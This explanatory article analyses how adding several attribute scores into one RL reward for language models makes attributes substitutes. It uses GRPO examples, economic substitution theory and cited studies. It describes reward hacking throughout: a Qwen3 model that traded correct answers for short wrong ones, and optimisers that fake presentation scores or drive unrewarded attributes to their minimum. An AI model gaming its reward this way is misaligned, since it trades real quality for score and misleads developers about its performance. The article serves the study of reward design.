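# Additive multi-attribute rewards: substitution between attributes and reward hacking

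## How a reward is built from several attribute scores

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, mostly to make the model better at solving problems, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. The model writes an output in response to a prompt, a scoring procedure assigns the output a number called the *reward*, and the training program slightly changes the model's parameters. The model being trained is called the *policy*. It defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

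The reward is a single number, but developers usually care about several things at once. Take the prompt "What is the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21?", which comes from a 2026 preprint discussed below. A good output gives the right answer (4), puts it where a program can find it, and doesn't ramble. Each of these is an *attribute*, one respect in which an output can be good or bad. A scorer gives the output a number on each attribute, the *attribute score*, and an *aggregation rule* turns the attribute scores into the reward. The usual rule is addition:

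R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK

Here K is the number of attributes, r1 to rK are the attribute scores, and w1 to wK are weights that stay fixed during training. This rule is a *straight sum*. The list of scores, [r1, r2, ..., rK], is the output's *profile*.

### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is an ordinary program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward that adds an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. For a maths problem, the model has to write its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a program checks it against the known result. A second set of rules checks the format of the response. The preprint *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) instead weights accuracy more heavily. It gives 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for good formatting, so an output can score 1.1, 1.0,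 0.1 or 0.

No program can check whether a reply is helpful or tactful, so for attributes like these developers train a second neural network, a *reward model*, to predict the ratings that people or other AI systems would give. An influential early design with many attributes was ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They added a layer to an 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama-3 8B, to predict 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple that brought its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. A small extra network then computes the weights from the prompt, and these are never negative and add up to 1.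 Most of the weight can go to safety for a prompt that invites a dangerous reply, or to helpfulness for a maths question. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, ArmoRM's reward for any output to a given prompt is still a sum of the corrected scores with fixed weights.

A current successor, *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, peer-reviewed), scores a response on ten safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race, gender or sexual orientation, and adds the scores with fixed weights. The researchers gave less weight to rules whose ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale, because those rules were poor at picking the response that people preferred (the correlation between spread and accuracy was −0.96 on one dataset). This is a sensible way to build an accurate predictor, but the weights don't reflect a decision about how much of one kind of safety should make up for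 a lapse in another. The same is true of ArmoRM's weights, which come from fitting human preferences between pairs of responses. Some designs use no weights. The preprint *IntelliAsk* (2026), for example, scores research questions for effort, evidence and grounding, and adds the three scores.

The third kind of scorer is an AI judge with a *rubric*, a checklist of written criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, working from a reference answer, and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A judge then decides which criteria an output meets. The preprint *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to calculate the reward from these decisions. The weights of the good criteria that the output meets and the bad ones that it avoids are added together, then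 divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric has two good criteria with weights 5 and 3, and a pitfall with weight 2. An output that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the pitfall gets (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An output with no useful content still gets 0.2 if it avoids the pitfall.

Real rewards often mix these scorers. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a preprint on questions about images, blends a yes/no score for the final answer with a rubric score, then adds a format score. Its reward is not purely additive, because a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for the good criteria.

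### From the reward to an update

Once every output has a reward, the training algorithm needs to decide which outputs to make more likely. A reward of 1 is good news on a hard prompt and bad news on an easy one, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. Older methods train another network to estimate what the policy usually earns. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other. Each output gets an *advantage*:

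advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with a limit on how far a single step can go. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question. Four are enough to see the arithmetic. Say the scorers check correctness, format and length on the remainder problem, each score is 0 or 1, each weight is 1, and all four outputs run too long:

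| Output | Correct | Format | Short | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer, good format | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B: right answer, bad format | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: wrong answer, good format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: wrong answer, bad format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so A's normalized reward is (2 − 1) / 0.71 = 1.41. The policy becomes more likely to write outputs like A and less likely to write outputs like D. B and C have rewards equal to the mean, so they don't push the policy in either direction.

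Only differences in reward within the group matter here. If all four outputs had earned 2, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt, no matter how many of the answers were wrong, as the preprint *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. Similarly, brevity has no effect in the table because none of the four outputs was short. If one had been, brevity would have affected the advantages.

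Many recipes add a brake. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that chases its score without limit will sooner or later find them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style preprint, gives this as the reason for the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

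average reward − β · KL(policy, reference)

where the reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and β sets how strong the penalty is. The KL term is the average, over outputs that the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output is now than it was under the reference. An output that has become four times as probable costs β × 1.39. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, that is about 0.055. Even an output that has become a million times as probable costs only 0.55, roughly half of what one satisfied attribute pays in the table. (This is a rough comparison, because *DeepSeekMath* applies the penalty token by token in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.)

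The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and β determines how close. It depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on which attributes changed, so it penalises a move towards better mathematics as much as an equally large move towards shorter guesses. Some recipes leave the penalty out of the objective, including the one in the preprint *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

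### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the training reward while lowering what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. They compare two reward functions: the *proxy*, which training uses, and the *true reward*, which captures what people want. Write J1(π) for the average reward of a policy π according to the proxy, and J2(π) for its average according to the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

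J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

In other words, the order flips. Moving from π to π′ looks like progress by the proxy and is a step backwards in truth.

Their example is a cleaning robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives each room 1. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen (1), although the kitchen is truly worth 3 and the other two rooms together only 2.5. The proxy correctly records which rooms the robot cleaned, so the fault lies entirely in the weights. If the true values were 1, 1.5 and 2, the same proxy would be safe, because it would not rank any two sets of rooms in the wrong order.

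The definition is so strict that almost every training reward counts as hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Knowing that a reward is hackable in this sense therefore isn't enough to predict whether training will go wrong. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which the preprint *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is more relevant to that practical question. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it counts the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

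Experimenters can't measure the true reward directly, so they use a stand-in. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on one reward model and judged them with a larger, more reliable "gold" model. They took a rising training score and a falling gold score as a sign of hacking. When the reward has several attributes, experimenters can also do a cruder check by looking at each attribute's score to see whether the most important one has dropped.

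A policy can reach that state in two ways. One is *scorer exploitation*, where the policy gets a high attribute score without having the attribute. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so the reward model wrongly gave it a high score. This can happen with a single attribute, and the fix is a better scorer.

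The other route is *cross-attribute exploitation*, in which a model lets one attribute fall because its score on another makes up the reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one point for a correct answer and one point for using fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On the remainder problem, the version trained on correctness alone showed its working in 205 tokens and got the correct answer, 4. The version trained on the sum wrote 8 tokens with no working and gave the wrong answer, 1, though its brevity score was accurate because the output was short. Under the sum, both outputs earn one point, the first for correctness and the second for brevity.

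The routes can also combine. A policy might fool the scorer on one attribute and use the extra reward to offset a loss on another. Fixing the scorer would help, but because the reward is a sum, a genuine gain on one attribute could still offset a loss on another. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) stress in the preprint *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that this second kind of failure requires no invalid score.

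### Equal rewards for unequal outputs

Adding the scores loses the information about which attributes an output satisfied. In the table, output B has the profile [1,0,0], a right answer in a bad format, and output C has [0,1,0], a wrong answer in a good format. With equal weights, both earn 1, as does an output that is only short, [0,0,1]. GRPO receives only the sums, so it treats all three alike.

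Unequal weights break this particular tie. With weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.1 for format, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. But format can still make up for correctness in the average reward. A policy that goes from never formatting its answers properly to always doing so gains 0.1 in average reward, exactly enough to offset a ten-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

Another repair, used in the preprint *GDPO* (2026), is to compare outputs within the group on each attribute separately and then add the results. *BalCapRL* (2026), also a preprint, proves that adding first maps many different profiles to one training signal, and that adding afterwards generally does not. B and C in the table would still tie, for example, because half the group passes on correctness and half on format, so the two attributes have the same spread. If one output in eight were correct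 and four in eight well formatted, dividing by the spread would make a pass on correctness worth about 3.0 and a pass on format 2.0. A gain on one attribute can still offset a loss on another, at a rate that now depends on the other outputs in the group.

Adding the scores may make the attributes substitutes in the exact sense economists use, but that would not by itself show that the sum helps a policy to cheat. If the scores are accurate, and the developers' own values add up in the same way with the same weights, then the developers would accept every trade between attributes that raises the sum.

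## When adding scores makes attributes substitutes

Economists use "substitutes" in at least three senses. Two brands of butter are substitutes because a shopper would willingly swap one for the other. A car and a bicycle are substitutes because someone who owns a car gets less out of a bicycle. Tea and coffee are substitutes because people buy more tea when coffee gets more expensive. Ordinary goods often are substitutes in all three senses, but scores in a reward can be substitutes in some senses and not others.

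### The exchange rate

The *exchange rate* between two attributes is how much of one makes up for losing a unit of the other when the reward stays the same. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. Take a reward R that depends on two attribute scores, r1 and r2. The *marginal utility* of an attribute is the extra reward per extra unit of its score, or the slope of R in that score. If r1 falls a little, the reward drops by the slope in r1 times the fall. To cancel the drop, r2 has to rise until its own slope times the rise comes to the same amount. Each unit lost on r1 therefore needs

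exchange rate = (slope of R in r1) / (slope of R in r2)

units of r2.

In a straight sum, R = w1·r1 + w2·r2, the slope of R with respect to each score is that score's weight. The exchange rate is therefore w1/w2 whether the scores are high or low, which makes the attributes *perfect substitutes*. The same gain in helpfulness offsets a fall in safety from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 0.8.

The weights set a constant rate of exchange between attributes, but the range of each score limits how much a policy can trade, so one attribute can't always replace another entirely. With weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.1 for format, making up for one unit of correctness takes ten units of format, which a format score capped at 1 can't provide. Li and colleagues' sum of correctness and brevity had equal weights and equal ranges, so brevity could replace correctness completely.

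An additive reward can also apply a curved function to each score before adding, giving R = f1(r1) + f2(r2). The exchange rate is then the slope of f1 at r1 divided by the slope of f2 at r2. It can vary with the scores, but r1 affects only the numerator, r2 affects only the denominator, and a third attribute has no effect. Barten and Böhm's survey chapter *Consumer Theory* explains the converse, that if the exchange rate has this form, some sum of this kind ranks the options correctly.

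The fraction is the same at every level of both attributes only if both slopes are constant, so a straight sum is the only additive reward that makes the attributes perfect substitutes.

### Whether one attribute makes the other less valuable

The car and the bicycle illustrate a different test. *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024), a paper on competition between firms, states it in terms of differences. Measure how much an output gains from being correct when its format is bad, and measure the gain again when its format is good. If good format makes the gain smaller, correctness and format are substitutes. If good format makes it larger, they are complements. Here are three ways to pay for the same two attributes:

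| Aggregation rule | Neither | Correct only | Good format only | Both | Gain from correctness, bad format | Gain from correctness, good format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay 1 if either holds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pay 1 if both hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attributes are substitutes under the second rule and complements under the third. Under the sum, correctness adds 1 whatever the other attribute's score, so the attributes are *independent*, neither substitutes nor complements. This holds for every additive reward, linear or not, because raising r1 from a to b adds f1(b) − f1(a) whatever the value of r2.

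A straight sum thus makes two attributes perfect substitutes, since they trade off at a constant rate, even though the level of one doesn't affect the marginal utility of the other. The two properties are compatible because fixed marginal utilities give a constant exchange rate. In R = r1 + 2·r2, the marginal utilities of r1 and r2 are 1 and 2 at every level, so two units of r1 always replace one unit of r2.

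Economists largely moved away from the marginal-utility test because its result depends on which numbers represent someone's preferences. Suppose a shopper cares only about the total amount of butter, r1 + r2, where r1 and r2 are the amounts of two brands. The total, its square root and its square all rank baskets in the same order. But if utility is the square root, an extra pack of one brand adds less utility when the shopper already has plenty of the other, so the brands count as substitutes, whereas if utility is the square, the extra pack adds more and they count as complements.

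Weinstein (2020), in *Direct Complementarity*, gives the general formula. Write u1 and u2 for the marginal utilities, and u12 for the rate at which the marginal utility of the first good changes as the amount of the second goes up. If v = f(u) for some increasing function f, then

v12 = f′·u12 + f″·u1·u2.

The curvature f″ can have either sign and any size, so as long as both goods have some marginal utility, a suitable f can give v12 either sign without changing the order of any two baskets. According to Weinstein, economists were using the test by 1889, and Slutsky had noticed the problem by 1915.

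The objection is weaker for a reward. A shopper's choices between baskets reveal only how the shopper ranks them, so they can't show which of these functions is right. With a reward, the developer chooses the numbers and the training algorithm uses them, so the test has a definite result.

### What happens when one attribute gets more expensive

Economists instead came to define substitutes by what people buy. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) gives the two most prominent definitions. Goods are *gross substitutes* if people buy more of one when the price of the other rises and their income stays the same. They are *net substitutes* if people buy more of one when the price of the other rises and they receive just enough extra income to be as well off as before. The net definition, which comes from Hicks and Allen's 1934 work, therefore excludes changes in buying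 that occur because the price rise makes people poorer.

Improving an attribute of a policy's output uses resources. For example, checking every claim in a reply takes tokens, and a cap on the reply's length limits those tokens much as a budget limits spending. The equivalent of an attribute's price is the amount of this budget that one more unit of the attribute uses. The analogy is loose, because that amount isn't constant and work on one attribute can help another.

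Under an additive reward in which every attribute has diminishing marginal utility, any two attributes are net substitutes. Houthakker's *Additive Preferences* (1960) worked out what additivity implies for how demand responds to prices and income, and Barten and Böhm include a proof of the result about net substitutes. They show that the net effect of one good's price on demand for another is the product of three numbers. Two are income effects, meaning how much more of each good people would buy with slightly more money, and the third is the same for every pair. All three are positive when every good has diminishing marginal utility.

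Intuitively, if one attribute becomes harder to increase, the easiest way to keep the same reward is to have less of it and more of the others. In an additive reward, no other attribute loses value when that attribute declines, so all the others increase. However, if a single attribute has increasing marginal utility, the pairs that don't include it become net complements, a case that Barten and Böhm call pathological.

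Whether attributes count as substitutes can depend on whether the budget grows to make up for a higher cost. Suppose the reward is ln r1 + ln r2 + ln r3, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best plan spends a third of the budget on each attribute, whatever they cost. If the cost of r1 doubles and the budget stays the same, r1 halves while r2 and r3 don't change, so r1 is neither a gross substitute nor a gross complement for the others. Getting back to the original reward takes a 26 percent larger budget (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26). With that budget, r2 and r3 rise by 26 percent and r1 ends up 37 percent below its starting point, so r1 is a net substitute for the other two.

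Training doesn't increase the policy's budget when an attribute turns out to be difficult, so the gross definition is closer to what a developer would observe. If a reward has only two attributes, they are almost trivially net substitutes, because under any aggregation rule, even a product of the two scores, one has to rise when the other falls to keep the reward level.

### How close a sum can come to fixed proportions

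The three senses leave open how easily a policy can trade one attribute for another under an additive reward. That depends on the curvature of the functions. A standard family of rewards has a single number, ρ (rho), that sets the curvature:

R = r1^ρ/ρ + r2^ρ/ρ

Here ρ is at most 1 and the scores are positive. At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm takes its place: R = ln r1 + ln r2. At ρ = 1 the reward is a straight sum with equal weights. For every ρ below 1, each attribute has diminishing marginal utility, because the slope r^(ρ−1) gets smaller as the score goes up. Dividing one slope by the other gives

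exchange rate = (r2/r1)^(1−ρ).

Suppose an output scores 1 on safety (r1) and 9 on helpfulness (r2). The table shows the exchange rate at that point, in units of helpfulness per unit of safety. It also shows how high helpfulness would have to rise to offset a drop in safety from 1 to 0.9.

| ρ | What each score adds | Elasticity of substitution | Exchange rate at (1, 9) | Helpfulness needed if safety falls to 0.9 |
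|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | infinite | 1 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 2√r | 2 | 3 | 9.31 |
| 0 | ln r | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| −1 | −1/r | 0.5 | 81 | no amount is enough |

In the last row, no gain in helpfulness can make up for the fall in safety, even though the reward is still a sum. Before the fall, the output earns −1/1 − 1/9, or about −1.11. Afterwards, the safety term alone is −1/0.9, which is the same value. The helpfulness term, −1/r2, approaches zero as helpfulness rises but is always negative, so the total stays below its original value.

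The *elasticity of substitution* measures how strongly the best mix of attributes responds to their relative cost. At the best mix, the exchange rate equals the cost of a unit of r1 divided by the cost of a unit of r2. (If it didn't, the policy could gain by shifting effort from one attribute to the other.) Solving for the mix gives

r2/r1 = (cost of r1 / cost of r2)^(1/(1−ρ))

and the exponent, 1/(1−ρ), is the elasticity. If safety becomes twice as expensive relative to helpfulness, the best ratio of helpfulness to safety quadruples at ρ = 0.5, doubles with the logarithm, and goes up by about 41 percent at ρ = −1. At ρ = −9 it barely moves, going up by 7 percent, and the exchange rate at (1, 9) is about 3.5 billion.

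As ρ goes towards minus infinity, the elasticity goes to zero and the ranking of outputs approaches the one given by the lower of the two scores. In that limit, called fixed proportions, raising helpfulness above safety adds nothing unless safety also rises. No value of ρ reaches the limit, but a developer can get as close to it as they want with a sum. Perfect substitution therefore comes from adding the scores linearly, not from addition itself.

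A sum can even include a minimum standard. Barten and Böhm discuss a utility function from the 1940s and 1950s, due to Geary and Stone, that adds the terms β·ln(r − γ), where β is a weight and γ is an amount the person is committed to buying. Suppose a developer sets a floor of 0.9 for safety and none for helpfulness, and weights the two terms equally. With helpfulness at 0.5, a unit of safety is worth 10 units of helpfulness when safety is 0.95, and 50 units when safety is 0.91. This exchange rate grows without limit as safety approaches the floor. The logarithm is undefined at or below the floor, so the developer would need a separate rule for outputs with those safety scores.

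### When a sum can represent what people want

A sum of scores may not rank outputs the way the developer would. It can do so only if the developer's preferences satisfy a condition called *preferential independence*. For any group of attributes, the developer's preference between two combinations of levels must stay the same regardless of the levels at which all the other attributes are held fixed.

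Economist Ted Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example that breaks the condition. A commuter with 10 gallons of petrol prefers a car to a bicycle, but without petrol she prefers the bicycle. Her choice between the two depends on petrol, so no sum of separate values for cars, bicycles and petrol can represent her preferences. Similarly, an AI system's confidence in its reply is welcome when the reply is correct but harmful when it is wrong, so the developer can't give confidence a value without knowing whether the reply is correct.

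If at least three attributes matter, a sum of per-attribute scores can represent the preferences if and only if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. Bergstrom credits the first satisfactory general proof to Debreu, whose *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* appeared as a discussion paper in 1959.

With only two attributes the condition is different, and checking each attribute separately isn't enough. Bergstrom's counterexample, in the notation used here, is R = r1 + r2 + r1·r2². More of either attribute is always better, whatever the level of the other, and still no sum gives the same ranking. The proof takes a few steps:

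- The profiles (1, 1) and (3, 0) both earn 3, so a sum that gives the same ranking would need f1(1) + f2(1) = f1(3) + f2(0).
- The profiles (3, 2) and (8, 1) both earn 17, so it would also need f1(3) + f2(2) = f1(8) + f2(1).
- Adding the two equations and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves f1(1) + f2(2) = f1(8) + f2(0).
- The profiles (1, 2) and (8, 0) would therefore have to tie, but they earn 7 and 8.

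The requirement that such ties line up is called *double cancellation*, and Debreu showed that it settles the two-attribute case.

These results are easiest to apply to attributes that vary smoothly, but many scores in AI training are pass or fail. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* covers a mixture of the two kinds. An attribute is *solvable* if, roughly, adjusting it can exactly balance a difference elsewhere. Length is close to solvable, but a pass/fail check isn't. The theorem requires only two solvable attributes. If adding scores works for those two and the independence condition holds, it also works for all the attributes together.

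Whether people's preferences satisfy these conditions is an empirical question, and the evidence on shoppers suggests that they don't. Deaton (1974), in *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences*, showed that if preferences are additive and people buy many goods, how strongly a good's sales respond to price must be roughly proportional to how strongly they respond to income. He found no sign of this in British spending on 37 kinds of non-durable goods between 1954 and 1970. He also fitted an additive model to the same data, using the demand system that follows from Geary and Stone's function. For almost a quarter of the goods, the fitted model implied that people buy more when the price rises. Deaton concluded that additive preferences are "almost certain to be invalid in practice".

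Choosing how to spend a household's money is very different from weighing correctness against brevity, so this isn't evidence about AI developers' preferences. It does suggest that additivity is a strong assumption to make about anyone's preferences without checking, even when the sum contains curved terms.

### The same ranking on a different scale

A reward formula can contain a product of scores and still rank outputs the same way as a sum with one term per score. Bergstrom's example is R = 1 + r1 + r2 + r1·r2, which equals (1 + r1)(1 + r2). Its logarithm is ln(1 + r1) + ln(1 + r2). Taking the logarithm doesn't change which of two outputs ranks higher, because the logarithm is an increasing function. Similarly, if both scores are positive, the product r1·r2 gives the same ranking as ln r1 + ln r2, the ρ = 0 case in the table.

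The product and the sum of logarithms can still rank policies differently, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose policy A always writes outputs that score 0.5 on both attributes, while policy B's outputs score 0.9 on both half of the time and 0.1 on both the other half. B has the higher average product, 0.41 against 0.25 for A. But A has the higher average sum of logarithms, −1.39 against −2.41 for B, because the logarithm penalises B's bad outputs much more heavily than the product does.

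The scale also matters in GRPO, even within a single group of outputs. The four outputs to the remainder problem earned 2, 1, 1 and 0. Squaring those rewards, or taking their square roots, keeps the outputs in the same order but changes the advantages:

| Output | Advantage, original reward | Advantage, squared reward | Advantage, square root of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer, good format | +1.41 | +1.67 | +1.08 |
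| B: right answer, bad format | 0 | −0.33 | +0.28 |
| C: wrong answer, good format | 0 | −0.33 | +0.28 |
| D: wrong answer, bad format | −1.41 | −1.00 | −1.64 |

Training with the squared reward makes outputs like B and C less likely, while training with the square-root reward makes them more likely, even though C's answer is wrong.

If a developer doubles every reward, or adds 5 to all of them, GRPO's advantages stay the same, because normalizing within the group cancels the change. Bergstrom proves that multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant are the only changes that keep a smoothly varying sum additive while preserving its ranking. For example, the only additive form of the ranking given by r1·r2 is log r1 + log r2, apart from changes of this kind.

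Whether a steady mediocre policy is better than an erratic one is a separate judgement from how to rank individual outputs, so such a ranking doesn't show that logarithms are the right scale for averaging. According to its summary, Debreu's paper also treats choices that involve chance and choices with independent factors as different situations, although the same mathematics covers both.

Average reward is also a sum over outputs. If the policy writes output i with probability p_i, that sum is Σ_i p_i·R_i, whether or not R is linear in the attribute scores. A gain in reward on one output can therefore offset a loss on another at a constant rate, even if the reward function allows hardly any trade between attributes within a single output.

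This matters most for pass/fail scores. A score that is always 0 or 1 has at most two values after any transform, and a straight line fits any two points, so the transform can change the attribute's weight but can't add curvature. If a developer transforms each output's pass/fail scores for correctness and format and then adds them, the policy's two pass rates are still perfect substitutes in the average reward.

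## What an optimiser does with a straight sum

The exchange rate between two attributes determines which trades leave the reward unchanged. Whether a policy gains from a trade also depends on the resources needed to produce each attribute. To separate this incentive from the details of training, we assume for now that the policy is a perfect *optimiser*, meaning it always finds the highest reward its resources allow. Real training only approximates this.

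### All the effort goes to one attribute

Say a policy has 10 units of effort to spend on each reply, where a unit might be a few hundred tokens of reasoning. A point of accuracy costs 2 units and a point of presentation costs 1. The reward is the accuracy score plus the presentation score, and neither score has a maximum. These are some of the ways to spend the budget:

| Effort on accuracy | Effort on presentation | Accuracy | Presentation | Reward |
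|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Moving one unit of effort from accuracy to presentation always loses half a point of accuracy and gains one point of presentation. The sum is therefore highest with no accuracy and 10 points of presentation.

If attribute i has weight wi and each point of it takes ci units of effort, a unit of effort spent on it adds wi/ci to the reward. In a straight sum with constant ci, this ratio stays the same however high the score gets, so the attribute with the highest ratio is the best use of every unit of effort.

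Adjusting the weights doesn't produce a balance. If accuracy has a weight of 1.9, the policy still puts the whole budget into presentation, and at 2.1 it puts the whole budget into accuracy. At exactly 2, every way of using up the budget gives a reward of 10, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. A developer who wants 3 points of accuracy and 4 of presentation can't reliably get that mix by choosing weights.

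This isn't necessarily reward hacking. If the developer values a point of each attribute equally, 10 points of presentation is the best result the budget allows. But if a point of accuracy is worth three times as much to them as a point of presentation, moving from all accuracy to all presentation raises the reward from 5 to 10 while lowering the true value from 15 to 10.

The same arithmetic applies when the scarce resource is time. The preprint *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can collect a large reward, M, at its final goal, but going there means spending a very long time in an ordinary state. The designer also gives it M/20 for each moment at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a step towards the final one. If the agent can spend at most some fraction of its time at the final goal, and that fraction is less than a twentieth, it earns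 more on average by staying at the intermediate goal forever.

An optimiser may divide its effort between attributes, instead of putting it all into one, if each further unit of effort improves an attribute by less. The preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes this assumption, and its agent also divides a fixed budget to maximise a weighted sum. For example, let accuracy be the square root of the effort spent on it, and presentation twice the square root. Maximising the equal-weight sum then puts 2 units of effort into accuracy and 8 into presentation, for scores of 1.41 and 5.66. Accuracy gets some effort because the first small amount raises its score very quickly. If that first amount raises an attribute's score only modestly, the optimiser may still neglect the attribute completely.

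### What a faked score pays for

Suppose the presentation scorer has a flaw that lets the policy fake a point of presentation with 0.1 units of effort, perhaps by adding headings that the scorer mistakes for clear organisation. A unit of effort now earns 10 points if spent on faking, 1 on real presentation and 0.5 on accuracy. The optimiser spends the whole budget on faking, which raises the score to 100 and leaves the reply with no accuracy and no real presentation. To make accuracy the better option again, the developer would have to give it more than 20 times the weight of presentation.

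A faked gain of d on attribute j offsets a real loss of (wj/wi)·d on attribute i. Because the exchange rate wj/wi is constant, a large enough faked gain can offset any real loss. With equal weights, 5 faked points of presentation offset the loss of 5 points of accuracy, which is all the accuracy the effort budget could have produced. Faking those points takes half a unit of effort. A policy that had put all its effort into accuracy could free that much by giving up a quarter of a point of accuracy.

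A flaw in one scorer can therefore ruin an attribute whose own scorer works perfectly. A point of accuracy still adds 1 to the reward, but faking is a better use of the same effort. (Attributes that share effort, so that work on one also improves the other, would behave differently.)

### What a cap changes

Most real scores have a maximum. If attribute j can't score above Mj, no fake can add more than Mj to its score, so it can pay for a loss of at most (wj/wi)·Mj on attribute i. A cap also changes the optimiser's plan. It fills up the attribute with the most reward per unit of effort, then moves on to the next. Here is the example again with a cap of 4 on each score:

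| Scores | Presentation scorer | Accuracy | Real presentation | Faked presentation | Reward | Real points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Accurate | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No cap | Can be faked | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cap of 4 | Accurate | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Cap of 4 | Can be faked | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

With an accurate scorer, the optimiser puts the first 4 units of effort into presentation and the other 6 into accuracy, which gains 3 points. With 12 units it would reach both caps, so under caps it has to trade one attribute against the other only when it has too little effort to reach both.

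In the last row, faking 4 points of presentation takes only 0.4 units, which leaves enough to raise accuracy to its cap. The flaw therefore increases accuracy but eliminates real presentation. A developer who values the two equally is worse off, but one who values accuracy more than four times as much as presentation is better off with the flawed scorer.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in the preprint *Alignment via Generalization*, use caps as a general principle. They split what a developer wants into many requirements, each with its own error measure, set of situations and threshold for acceptable error. The objective is to minimise the probability that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement. Their example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Better imitation on routine roads lowers the average error, which could hide worse responses to rare hazards.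 With a threshold for each requirement, improving routine driving beyond its threshold can't compensate for failures with hazards.

This stops exceeding one requirement from offsetting a failure on another, but meeting one can still offset a failure. Suppose the developer requires 4 points of accuracy and 4 of presentation. The first takes 8 units and the second 4, so a budget of 10 can meet either requirement but not both. An accurate reply with poor presentation and an inaccurate one with good presentation each violate half the requirements, so they tie. The fixed reward for each criterion in a rubric creates the same kind of tie when the weights are equal.

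### Attributes that the reward leaves out

Accuracy was at least part of the reward in the examples above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens to attributes that the reward omits altogether. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that people care about. People's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each one, which means that more of any attribute is always better.
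- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is continuous and also strictly increasing in each attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The agent gets a *proxy* utility function that depends on only some of the attributes. It changes the world gradually, always staying within the feasible states, and its proxy utility approaches the highest feasible value.

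Their Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the process converges to some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute ended above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the agent could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. Proxy utility would go up, so the process can't have converged.

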